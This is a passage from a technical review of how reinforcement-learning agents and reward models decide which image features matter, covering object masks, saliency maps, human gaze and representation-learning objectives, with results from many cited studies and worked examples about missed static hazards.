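| Pong, opponent sometimes stands still | −4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| MsPacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 7,188 |
| MsPacman, second-level maze | 168 | 435 | 426 | 264 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| Riverraid, recolored | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 7,995 |
| Riverraid, river straightened | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the recolored games. New colors ruined the pixel agents' scores in Boxing and Riverraid, while agents using binary masks or planes, which contain no colors, lost almost nothing. Agents using object masks, which keep the fighters' colors, lost about a fifth of their score in Boxing.

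The Pong result is harder to explain. Pixel agents tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and they fail when the opponent stops moving. The masks helped even though they left the opponent visible. Blüml and colleagues think masking leads the network to rely on the ball's position near its own paddle. The effect varied a lot between runs, with an interval from −2 to 20 for binary masks.

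In MsPacman, the masked agents never saw the maze, yet the object-mask agents scored 5,880, against 3,174 for agents given pixels. The walls determine where the player can go, but the maze was always the same, so the agents could learn where the walls were by bumping into them. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the walls were irrelevant.

### Why the missing river went unnoticed

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet up a river and crashes on touching the bank. The object masks removed the river, yet the object-mask agents scored almost the same as the pixel agents (7,939 and 7,849). When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river and gave it a constant width, the pixel agents lost 15% of their score and the object-mask agents lost 63%.

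The bank is fixed, so a policy, like a reward model, can memorize it without seeing it. Each crash loses the agent points it could have earned later, so training favors steering that avoids crashes on the usual course. The agents saw only the last four frames, so they presumably used the ships and other listed objects as landmarks for the next bend.

Other measurements in the same paper support this reading, since they suggest that the straight river was easier for agents that could see it. In a second evaluation, where the game occasionally repeated the agent's previous action, the pixel agents scored slightly more on the straight river than on the original (8,104 versus 7,888), while the object-mask agents again fell to about 2,900. An older pixel agent trained with a different algorithm, DQN, improved from 8,987 on the original river to 13,066 on the straight one.

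Agents can fail in a new layout even when the fixed feature is in their input. The pixel agents in MsPacman saw every wall but still lost 95% of their score in the second-level maze. They had trained in only one maze, so their training hadn't required them to use the walls. If layouts may change, a designer needs both the walls in the input and several layouts in the training data.

This problem would be harder to fix if the mask were on a reward model. OCCAM's agents could resume training on the straight river, where the score would still penalize every crash, and memorize the new course. But a reward model that had learned the old course from human labels, with the river masked from its input, would penalize flying where the bank used to be. People would have to label runs on the new river before more policy training could help, because until then it would only fit the policy to that error.

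### Masking what the model must reconstruct

A milder approach leaves the input unmasked and masks a training target instead. It suits agents that learn a world model and practice inside it. Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents, compresses each camera image into a short code. From this code, the network must reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. When a busy video plays in the background, the network uses much of the code to store the video because it has to reconstruct the whole image.

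*Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and Fox, 2025) introduces Segmentation Dreamer, which changes only the image that the network must reconstruct, blanking everything outside the listed objects. The network still receives the full camera image and has to predict the true reward, so it can still encode an unlisted feature that affects the reward.

The tests of Segmentation Dreamer used six simulated control tasks with driving videos as backgrounds, with four runs per method. Ordinary Dreamer failed on all six. With perfect masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer did about as well on most tasks as ordinary Dreamer did without the videos. It was also the only method that learned to swing up a pole when the reward came only for holding it upright.

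A direct comparison favors masking the target over masking the input. In one version, Kim and colleagues adapted a segmentation model with a single example image and applied its masks either to the target alone or to both the target and the input.

| Task | Target masked, input whole | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 619 ± 35 | 524 ± 37 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 ± 27 | 689 ± 39 |
| Walker Run | 730 ± 13 | 589 ± 28 |
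| Reacher Easy | 597 ± 97 | 642 ± 116 |

The difference on Reacher Easy is well within the margin of error. On the other three tasks, masking the input lowered the score by 95 to 157 points, because each segmentation error hid part of the scene from the agent. If the input is left unmasked, a segmentation error only corrupts a training target, and the agent doesn't need the segmentation model after training.

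Segmentation Dreamer also partly corrects for missed objects. A second output of the world model learns to predict the segmentation model's mask. If this output marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model does not, training skips the reconstruction error at that pixel. On Cheetah Run, this raised the return from 486 to 619. The correction works when the segmentation model finds an object in most frames and misses it in a few. An object that isn't on the list is missing from every mask, so the second output won't learn to mark it either.

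The method assumes that someone who knows the task can easily say which parts of the image matter. This assumption failed once in the researchers' own experiments. For Cheetah Run, they listed the cheetah's body but left out the ground it runs on, and the agent did worse than Dreamer without distractions. Adding the ground to the mask made learning faster and closed much of the gap. The cheetah pushes against the ground at every stride, but the ground is easy to think of as background because it never moves.

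Kim and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot that had to follow a lane. They correctly listed the lane as the object to keep and removed everything else from the target. After training in simulation, the robot earned an average return of 106 on a real track, while ordinary Dreamer of the same size earned −120. The lane is a static feature too, and the object mask preserved it because they had listed it.

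### Letting the policy choose the objects

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, do without a hand-written list. Their method also changes Dreamer's reconstruction target, but it works out relevance from the policy. For each pixel, it measures how much a small change would alter the policy's action. A segmentation model divides the image into objects, and every pixel in an object receives that object's average sensitivity. After rescaling so that the average weight is 1, the final weight is

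W″ = 0.9 · W′ + 0.1.

Suppose the policy responds only to a cheetah that fills 10 pixels of a 100-pixel image. Each cheetah pixel gets a weight of 9.1, and every other pixel gets 0.1. Hutson and colleagues included the 0.1 so that no pixel is ignored completely, because a new policy is bad at telling what matters and a world model that followed it too closely could get stuck.

The method was tested in a difficult environment, built so that the background changes with the agent's own actions. A world model can predict such a background perfectly, but doing so doesn't help with the task. Over three runs of Cheetah Run, the method scored 383 and ordinary Dreamer 158. The weights account for only part of this gain, because another component of the method, which discourages the image code from repeating the agent's last action, scored 324 on its own. On Hopper Stand, only one of the method's three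 runs produced a successful policy, but none of the baselines that learn a world model produced any.

Hutson and colleagues state a different limitation from the one in Segmentation Dreamer. They assume that each pixel belongs to a single object and that objects can be ranked by importance. Fixed features pose a further difficulty, because a policy that has memorized a river may not respond to the river's pixels at all, and the method would then give the river little weight. The method could also make the opposite error and give a fixed feature too much weight. Hutson and colleagues suspect that when a background never changes in training, the policy can be very sensitive to changes in it because it has never had to cope with any.

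Surfaces caused trouble in Hopper Stand too. With a video background, the score fell from 418 to 187 with a smaller segmentation model and rose to 465 with a larger one. The researchers suspect that the smaller model had difficulty separating the platform from the gray video behind it. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model had just three runs and the scores varied very widely, but it agrees with the missing ground in Cheetah Run.

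### Rewards computed from a target's mask

Object masks can also be used directly in the reward. As with the missed microwave handle, the aim is to avoid rewarding the right motions when they don't produce the right result. In one run with VIP on Verghese and Atkeson's cloth-folding task, the robot learned to skip the first corner of the cloth, move its gripper to the opposite corner and stop there.

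Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler quantity, the size of the target in the picture. A camera near the robot's gripper looks ahead, so an apple fills more of the image as the gripper approaches. If A is the fraction of pixels inside the apple's mask, the reward is

R = 2 / (1 + exp(−10A)) − 1.

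This reward term rises from 0 when the apple is out of view toward 1 when it fills the image, and it rises fastest while the apple is small. The full reward in the reaching experiments also subtracts 1 at every step to encourage speed and keeps a bonus for arriving, which still depends on the measured distance to the target.

In simulation, this reward worked about as well as one based on the true distance, and training was steadier. Shahriar and colleagues then used it to teach an arm to pick up objects, adding terms for touching and lifting and counting the mask only when the target was between the gripper's fingers. Nine of the 11 runs exceeded 90% success, compared with two of 11 when the robot received the target's coordinates and a distance-based reward. The two setups differ in both the policy's input and the reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

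A reward with this formula penalizes both delay, because every step lowers the total, and losing sight of the target. It can penalize an obstacle only incidentally, if the obstacle blocks the camera's view.

Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and the apple. On the direct route, the apple fills 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image over four steps. The detour takes two more steps, during which the apple stays at 5%.

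| Apple's share of the image | Reward for the step, after subtracting 1 | Steps, direct route | Steps, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | −0.76 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | −0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | −0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | −2.48 | −3.99 |

Both routes earn the same final bonus, so the route through the glass scores 1.51 points higher overall. A separate penalty for breaking the glass would have to exceed that to change the robot's route. The reward in the pick-up experiment likewise had no term for the two to four other objects on the table.

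Adding the glass to the apple's mask would make matters worse, because the reward would then increase as the gripper approached the glass. A list of relevant objects has to record whether the robot should reach each one, avoid it, or leave it as it was. Subtracting the area of the glass from the reward isn't a good fix either, because this penalizes seeing the glass up close rather than touching it. The robot could avoid the penalty by turning the camera away and still hit the glass with its elbow.

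The reward can't measure how the robot treats the target either, because the masks in these experiments were boxes, and a box around a cup doesn't show where the handle is. The method also needs a camera that moves with the robot, because an untouched apple stays the same size in a ceiling camera's image however close the gripper gets.

Errors in the mask become errors in the reward, and a policy can learn to seek them out. In *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (2025), another version of the same work, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues trained a physical arm to reach four objects on a table, using masks from one of two detectors. With Detic, the arm learned to reach its targets within 60,000 steps. Grounding DINO often detected the target where there was none, and the arm pursued these false detections and failed to reach the real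 objects. In 100,000 steps, the arm completed 1,000 episodes with Grounding DINO and 3,328 with Detic. Episodes were limited to 100 steps, so practically every Grounding DINO episode ran out of time.

Grounding DINO worked well in another experiment, in which the policy trained in simulation with perfect masks and used the detector only after training, to locate the target. The robot arm came within 15 cm of its target in 92% to 96% of trials. The two experiments used different robots and training algorithms, but a plausible reason for the difference in results is that a policy can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes only if those mistakes increase its reward during training.

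### Choosing the list, the surfaces and the fallback

The list usually comes from an engineer who knows the task, and sometimes from a language model that reads the instruction. Either can leave something out, so the first question is whether a complete list is possible. The preprint of *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) excluded Atari from the method's scope because relevance there can be hard to specify. Riverraid is one game where this is true. The 2025 version adds the example of driving, where obstacles matter but no one can name them all in advance.

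When the designer cannot list every hazard in advance, it is safer to list things known to be harmless, such as a television in the corner, and mask only those. This removes fewer distractors, but forgetting an item leaves clutter in the image instead of hiding a hazard. An intermediate option is to keep the background as a separate item. *SegDAC* does this for a policy by including the word "background" in every list, which improved generalization in its experiments. MOREL's second network serves a similar purpose by covering the objects that its motion masks miss.

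Surfaces and boundaries belong on the list if the robot can touch them, fall off them or cross them. Most people don't think of the floor, the table edge, the walls or markings as objects, so compiling the list means asking about them explicitly. A box works as a mask for a cup, but a box around a painted line that runs diagonally across the image covers the whole image, so lines and edges need outlines from a segmentation model. A rule that nothing visible marks, such as a height limit, needs its own term in the reward because an image mask can't represent it.

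Finally, the system needs a rule for when the detector misses something. Missing a target is fairly harmless, because the empty mask lowers the reward and gives the robot a reason to look around. But if the detector misses a hazard, the empty mask looks the same as a clear desk, so the robot carries on. The system should therefore assume by default that a hazard is still there. This is easy for static objects, because a laptop that was on the desk a second ago is almost certainly still on it. With a fixed camera, the system can reuse the laptop's last outline until the detector finds it again or clearly detects bare desk in its place. If the camera moves, a tracker has to update the outline's position.

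Persistence doesn't help with an object that the detector never finds. The detector is most likely to miss objects in new surroundings, where a memorized layout also stops working. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that methods for removing information often assume that the part that removes it will work on unseen images. They build a learned mask into the policy's attention layers, which improved performance on unseen tasks in Procgen, a set of games with varying levels. Their method applies to policies, so a designer who masks a reward model has to check the detector separately, on images from the rooms where the robot will work and with each listed hazard in several positions.

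## Using saliency maps and human gaze

An object list contains only what people think to write down. Saliency methods are used to find important regions without a list, but the word "saliency" covers four different quantities, which mark different regions as important.

| Kind | How it is computed | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level contrast | Local differences in color, brightness and edge direction | As a baseline in the Atari comparison below |
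| Human gaze | Eye-tracker recordings, or a network trained to predict them | As an extra input, a mask, a training penalty or a prior over rewards |
| Network sensitivity | The change in a trained network's output when part of the image changes | Usually not at all, since people compute it afterwards to inspect the network |
| Learned mask | A small network gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 | Multiplies the image before the agent receives it |

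There are two common ways to measure network sensitivity. The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The occlusion method blurs a small region around pixel (i, j) and records how far the output moves:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖h(I) − h(I blurred at i, j)‖²,

where I is the image and h is the network's output or its last internal layer. Blurring the middle of a plain wall changes no pixels, so the wall's interior scores zero however much the network depends on it. Frame differencing had a similar blind spot for the middle of a white box.

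### MaDi and its successors

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, learn a mask on the policy's input from the reward signal alone. They place a small network, the Masker, in front of an ordinary agent. It dims each frame before the frame reaches the policy and the critic, the network that predicts future reward. Training reduces the critic's squared error,

( Q(s ⊙ M(s), a) − [r + γ Q(s′ ⊙ M(s′), a′)] )²,

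and the same error trains the Masker M. If the mask hides something the critic needs, the error rises and training makes those pixels visible again.

The pressure to darken pixels comes from blending training images with random photographs, not from this formula. The blending makes an irrelevant pixel vary at random while the correct prediction stays the same, so dimming that pixel gives the critic a steadier input.

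Grooten and colleagues trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, then tested them with unfamiliar videos in the background. MaDi's average return was 863, against 845 for SVEA, the same method without the Masker. In a harder test, where the floor also disappeared, MaDi scored 664 and SVEA 481. Without the blended photographs, the mask barely raised the score, from 175 to 183. On a physical arm reaching for a red dot on a screen, with videos behind the dot, MaDi earned a reward of 0.74 per step near the end of an episode and SVEA earned 0.47.

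Grooten and colleagues call their mask soft because its values lie between 0 and 1. The mask still changes the agent's input, unlike the training penalty described earlier as soft.

Later methods hide more of the image. *Focus On What Matters* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into foreground and background and pushes the foreground toward a preset share of the pixels. On all five control tasks, with both easy and hard video backgrounds, this method beat an earlier one based on network sensitivity. The foreground leaves out the floor under the simulated walker, which does no harm here, presumably because the floor is a fixed feature. Zhang and colleagues expect performance to drop when many things matter at once, as on a street full of pedestrians.

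*DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) computes the policy's mask from a depth image and lets mask values reach exactly zero. Across four robot-arm tasks, with and without visual changes, its average return was 311, against 200 for MaDi. In one example, its mask left 16% of the image visible, while MaDi's left 54% to 76%. Depth is stable when colors and lighting change, but a painted line has the same depth as the floor around it, so the mask can keep or remove that patch of floor but cannot respond to the line itself.

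### Hazards that training never included

A mask learned from reward keeps what helped predict reward in the agent's own experience. Suppose a robot learns to carry a mug across a desk that never has a laptop on it. The bare desk barely helps predict future reward, so the Masker learns to darken it. If a laptop appears after training, the Masker has seen no examples that would train it to leave the laptop visible. The video tests favor a Masker that darkens unfamiliar things, and such a Masker may darken the laptop too.

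A laptop that was always present can also be missing from the critic's saliency map. This can happen because the robot never touched the laptop, so the critic had no penalty to predict, or because the laptop never moved, so the critic could predict the penalty from the arm's position alone.

MaDi masks only the policy's input, so hitting the laptop would still lower the true reward, and more training could make the laptop visible again. This is harder if the mask reaches exactly zero, because a pixel clipped to zero passes no gradient back. That pixel can become visible again only if the weights it shares with other pixels in the mask network change.

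*MaDi* formally defines a pixel as a distraction if changing that pixel alone never alters the optimal policy or its value. Meeting this definition does not show that a pixel is safe to hide along with others. A laptop with one changed pixel is still recognizable, so every one of its pixels could qualify as a distraction, yet hiding them all removes the laptop. The aliasing test avoids this problem because it compares whole states before and after masking.

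### Human gaze in Atari

People have knowledge that a new agent lacks, so they might look at hazards that the agent has not met. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares human and agent attention in six Atari games. The gaze data came from expert players, who advanced the game nearly frame by frame so that their eyes could keep up. A network trained on these data then predicted where an expert would look in frames from the agents' games.

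Guo and colleagues computed occlusion maps for agents at successive stages of training and measured how closely each map matched predicted gaze, motion and low-level contrast. They then correlated each similarity with the agents' scores.

| Agent's attention compared with | Correlation between similarity and game score |
|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.813 |
| Motion, from optical flow | 0.404 |
| Low-level contrast | −0.258 |

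Untrained networks respond to contrast, and training shifts their attention toward what experts look at. Score and similarity to human gaze both rise over training, so the 0.813 correlation between them does not show that humanlike attention causes good play, though it does suggest that gaze is a better guide to relevance than motion. Even after training, the average correlation between the agents' saliency maps and human gaze was only 0.320.

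The agents also had trouble with new objects. In a late stage of Montezuma's Revenge that they had never reached, they attended to a familiar ladder but not to a new enemy that the gaze model highlighted. These agents had no mask, so the enemy was fully visible to them.

Human gaze can also miss relevant features. Expert players rarely looked at the counter of remaining lives in Breakout, while agents trained to put heavy weight on distant rewards did attend to it. In Seaquest, such agents attended to the oxygen bar when the human gaze model attended to an approaching enemy. People remember slow-changing information and check it only occasionally. A cook who knows that the back burner is hot may work beside it for minutes without looking at it, so a mask built from the cook's gaze would remove the burner.

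### Gaze in reward learning

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, reject a hard gaze mask for this reason: people may be using things they aren't looking at. They instead add a penalty when training a reward model from ranked demonstrations,

Σ g log(g / f), summed over image regions,

where g is the share of human gaze in a region and f is the share of the reward model's activation there. On 20 Atari games, policies trained on the resulting rewards beat those trained without gaze in 15. The average improvement was 390%, with a standard error of 204 points, so a few games account for much of it. Gaze also helped more than motion when they tried both in the same kind of penalty, though that comparison trained a policy directly. *GABRIL* (2025) continues this line of work with gaze-based regularization for imitation learning.

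The activation shares must add up to 1, so attention to an unwatched region reduces the share left for the watched one. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using unwatched regions, although Saran, Zhang and colleagues describe it as leaving them alone. If a person looks only at the mug and the model divides its activation equally between mug and laptop, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If the model puts 90% on the mug, the penalty falls to 0.11. The laptop stays in the input in both cases.

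An earlier study, *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019), used looking time as a prior over rewards. The researchers asked people to place a ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. The bowl and plate stood side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot and the placement alone could not show which object mattered. Adding gaze cut the loss of the learned policy by 67% with video demonstrations and by 54% when people guided the robot's arm by hand.

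The prior penalizes a candidate reward whenever object i received more looking time than object j but has a smaller weight. The size of the penalty is the ratio of the looking times. The printed formula compares signed weights, while the accompanying text speaks of their magnitudes, and neither version suits hazards:

- With signed weights, suppose a teacher watches a laptop for 3 seconds to avoid it and looks at the plate for 1 second. The correct reward gives the laptop a negative weight and the plate a positive one, so it incurs a penalty of 3.

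- With magnitudes, suppose a teacher who knows where the laptop is glances at it for 0.1 seconds and looks at the plate for 3. A correct reward that puts more weight on the laptop than on the plate incurs a penalty of 30.

The ladle task had no hazards, so the experiment could not reveal either problem.

### A driving reward that changed attention

Gaze methods use attention to shape a reward. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, studied the opposite direction, from reward to attention, in three simulated driving agents with the same architecture and training data. The basic reward penalizes collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal reward adds incentives to follow the planned route. The complete reward adds terms for comfort and speed, and a penalty based on time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the car would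 hit another road user if both kept their course:

0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC / 1.5).

The agents receive 280 inputs, of which 200 are points on the road, and assign each a share of a fixed attention budget.

| Share of attention | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road geometry | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | Not given | 4.2% | 5.6% |

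Agents rewarded for route-following attended far more to the route. Agents trained with the complete reward attended less to the route and more to other road users and the road itself, so the traffic penalty did not displace attention to static geometry. In 16 of 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, the complete agent attended more to other road users when no collision threatened, by an average of 151%. That average excludes the other ten scenarios, where the gap was absent or reversed.

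The TTC penalty may not explain all of this, because the comfort and speed terms were added at the same time. The attention analysis also used only one training run per reward, and the basic agent drove in only three scenarios and crashed in two of them. Still, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing the reward changed attention in a custom version of Pong.

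A trained agent's attention is a circular basis for a relevance prior because it reflects the reward used to train the agent. A mask that kept whatever an agent trained on the minimal reward attended to most would favor the route over other road users, just as that reward does.

### What a saliency map says about a reward

Researchers sometimes read a sensible-looking map as a good sign. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) says that attention maps of its Atari rewards suggest the networks were learning relevant features. The paper introduced the reward-learning method that Saran, Zhang and colleagues later extended with gaze.

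Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined how far such maps can be trusted. They trained reward models directly on the true rewards of Atari games, an easier problem than learning from people. In Breakout, the occlusion maps highlighted the ball. In Seaquest they highlighted the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this shortcut. (*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar focus on the scoreboard in a network that predicts future reward.)

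Judging by the maps, hiding the score should ruin the Seaquest reward but not the Breakout reward. Michaud and colleagues hid the score and trained new policies on the old reward models.

| Game | Return from true reward | Return from learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
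| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest reward became much noisier but lost less usefulness than the Breakout reward. The returns have no error bars, so the exact ranking may not hold, but the maps clearly did not predict which reward would transfer. One reason is that the maps treat every change in output alike. Doubling all rewards changes every output without changing the best policy. A tiny change can still alter what the agent does if it swaps the ranking of the two best states.

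A saliency map also does not show what rule the model has learned. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal block, Michaud and colleagues found a reward model that gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. This worked in training because the agent covered the block on arrival. The map hinted at this rule, but the researchers needed handmade images to establish it. When they deleted the goal, the model gave nearly full reward. Such a model would also reward an agent for destroying the goal.

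In language reward models, too, a component's attributed contribution to the score can differ from its actual effect. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two such models into contributions from their internal components, then swapped components between better and worse answers to measure their effects. The rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Saliency maps highlight regions of an image rather than parts of a network, but they can mislead in the same way. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 review which found that experiments had verified only 7% of the claims people drew from saliency maps.

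For a static hazard such as a laptop, the saliency map has to come from images that show the hazard in several positions. If the laptop stays dark in all of them, the reward model may be ignoring it, and someone should move the laptop and compare the scores. A bright laptop needs the same check, because the map doesn't show whether the model penalizes or rewards crossing it.

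## Training objectives that drop what is constant or uncontrollable

A saliency map shows what a finished network responds to, but the training objective often determines this much earlier. Many robots learn from a representation, a short list of numbers z that an encoder φ computes from each camera image. The policy or reward model takes z as input instead of the image. Engineers often train the encoder on videos or robot logs before choosing a task, and then freeze it.

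If the objective does not require the encoder to preserve information about the laptop, two desks that differ only in the laptop can get the same z. A frozen encoder then hides the laptop as completely as a hard mask would. The choice of objective is therefore a relevance prior, even without a hand-coded mask.

Two families of training objective can drop features that are constant or uncontrollable. Inverse models keep whatever helps predict which action the agent took between two frames. Time-contrastive objectives keep whatever distinguishes frames that are close in time from other frames.

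### What a representation has to keep

The aliasing test asks whether states that look the same after masking have the same reward. A policy needs more, because a laptop two steps ahead changes what the robot should do now without changing its current reward. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, give a stricter condition. A representation is sufficient if, for every reward function under consideration,

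φ(s) = φ(s′) implies Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(s′, a) for every action a.

Q\*(s, a) is the total future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If aliased states share the same Q\* values, Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, converges to the optimal policy. If they share only their best action, the representation can express the optimal policy, but Q-learning may not find it.

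Comparing Q\* for every action matters because, as *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves, a representation of the goal can predict values perfectly and still fail to determine actions. For example, a charging dock five steps to a robot's left has the same value as one five steps to its right, but the robot has to move in opposite directions to reach them.

Rakelly and colleagues apply their condition to three objectives based on mutual information. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty H about X. With Zₜ for the representation at time t and Aₜ for the action, the objectives are:

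- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ). The current representation and action should predict the next representation.

- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ). The current representation should predict a later one without knowing the action.

- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ). The representations before and after should reveal the action.

Only forward information is sufficient for every reward function. It keeps the position of a laptop that moves only between episodes, because that position is uncertain in advance and perfectly predictable from the previous frame. But it also keeps everything else that is predictable, including irrelevant clutter. A feature that is the same in every episode has no uncertainty, so it adds nothing to any of the three objectives.

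The proofs assume that the data cover every state and that training finds the exact maximum, so more data won't fix an objective that fails under these conditions.

### Why inverse models are insufficient

The mug robot can illustrate the counterexample for inverse models. The arm starts in the middle of the desk, and the laptop is on the left or the right with equal probability. The robot gets a reward of 1 for moving to the clear side and 0 for moving to the laptop's side.

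Suppose the encoder keeps only the arm's position. The positions before and after a move reveal the action, so inverse information is at its maximum. But the encoder gives both starting states the same z, so the policy can only guess which side is clear. It earns 0.5 on average instead of 1, the same drop that Rakelly and colleagues compute for their four-state example.

Making z predict the current reward as well does not fix the problem. The reward at the start is 0 wherever the laptop is, so the encoder can give both starting states the same z, record the reward after the move, and still predict every reward correctly. The policy has to guess, because z contains the information it needs only after the move.

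The repair works for a reward model because the new z contains enough information to compute the reward in every state. It therefore passes the aliasing test, even though it lacks information the policy needs. However, the repair requires the true reward while the encoder is training, and reward learning doesn't have it. If the arm is never over the laptop in the training data, training the encoder to predict the recorded rewards won't make it keep information about the laptop either.

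Rakelly and colleagues tested the three objectives in a simple video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 transitions of random play, trained an encoder with each objective, froze it, and trained a policy on its output. The policy received the game's true reward, so the encoder affected only the policy's input.

The policy learned more slowly and reached a lower return with the inverse encoder, and a decoder trained to locate the fruit from z made large errors. In a second version of the game, the agent had to open a gripper to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state does not predict its next one. The state-only encoder lost the gripper's state, and a decoder did little better than chance at telling whether the gripper was open. The forward encoder worked in both games. Adding random colored circles to the background widened the gap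 between the forward encoder and the others.

### From falling fruit to a laptop that stays put

The fruit in this game is uncontrollable but not static. The argument also covers a static laptop, because what matters is whether the feature helps identify the action. Fruit falls the same way wherever the paddle goes, and a laptop stays where it is wherever the arm goes. If the arm's movement already reveals the action, then

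H(A | arm before, arm after, laptop) = H(A | arm before, arm after).

The same holds for a goal the agent cannot move. If the encoder drops the charging dock, a goal image of the robot at its dock encodes only the robot's position. When someone moves the dock, the robot returns to the dock's old location.

Walls are a partial exception. If a robot tries to move but stays where it is, the wall's position helps predict which way it tried to go. The inverse-model objective therefore somewhat favors keeping information about obstacles that block motion, but not about a laptop that the arm can pass over.

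Inverse models remain in active use. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train an encoder together with a model that predicts the next z and an inverse model that predicts the action:

loss = error in the predicted z + λ · error in the predicted action.

Without the second term, the encoder could give every image the same z and predict it perfectly. In a test with one dot that the agent controlled and another that moved at random, the encoder kept the controlled dot and ignored the random one, because encoding unpredictable motion would have increased the first error without reducing the second. A motionless laptop is easy to predict, so encoding it would barely increase the first error, but it wouldn't reduce the second either. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps the laptop.

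z retains more information about objects that the agent moves. In a block-pushing task, a small network could recover the block's position from z almost perfectly (R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect) and its orientation less well (0.88). A competing method that spreads the values of z into a bell-shaped distribution scored 0.99 on orientation.

To plan, the robot searches for actions that bring its predicted z close to the z of a goal image. In a simulated cube-moving task, this method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the competing method. In a navigation task with two rooms, the wall appeared in z only as an empty band of positions that the agent never occupied. A hazard that the agent can enter would not leave such a gap if the training data included visits to it. The planning score has no term for hazards along the way, so a route through one would score better whenever it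 brought the robot closer to the goal.

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that later tasks need, and they call this a feature rather than a bug. That is reasonable if the later tasks concern only what the robot can control, but avoiding a laptop depends on something it cannot control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) more cautiously uses an inverse model to divide the representation z into controllable and uncontrollable parts, which made it more robust than the standard inverse loss did. A reward model can then use both parts.

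### Walls leave a trace and harmless-looking hazards do not

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, make the difference between walls and laptops precise. They split a state into three parts:

| Part | Controllable? | Affects how the controllable part moves? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | Yes | Yes | The arm |
| w | No | Yes | A wall |
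| e | No | No | A laptop that the arm can pass over |

One paper studies agents that learn many skills with distinguishable outcomes, and a model that infers which skill an agent used from where it started and ended. The part e doesn't help with this inference, so the representation can drop it. A representation that keeps all of y and w is sufficient for any reward that depends only on them. That guarantee doesn't cover a penalty for carrying a mug over a laptop, because the penalty depends on e.

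In three simulated environments, the representation responded roughly a thousand times or more as strongly to the real state as to added noise. This helped policies trained on the true reward, but the noise changed constantly and did not affect that reward.

The formal results cover static features less well than the table suggests. The proof that the representation ignores e assumes that every value of e can eventually follow every other, which is false for a laptop that never moves. The proof that it keeps w assumes that the agent could have reached any two states from a common starting point, which is false for two rooms with different permanent walls. So for features that stay constant within an episode, the proofs don't guarantee that the representation drops the laptop or keeps the walls.

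*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) proves that if a linear inverse model can reconstruct actions exactly, the encoder must preserve every direction of the state that actions can reach within a set number of steps. The theorem does not require the encoder to preserve anything else, including features the agent cannot influence.

### How the choice of negatives decides what survives

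Time-contrastive learning needs no record of actions, so it can use ordinary video. The encoder receives an anchor frame, a positive frame from shortly afterwards in the same episode, and a set of negative frames. Training raises the similarity between the anchor and the positive and lowers it between the anchor and the negatives. A common loss is

−log [ exp(score of positive) / sum of exp(score) over the positive and all negatives ].

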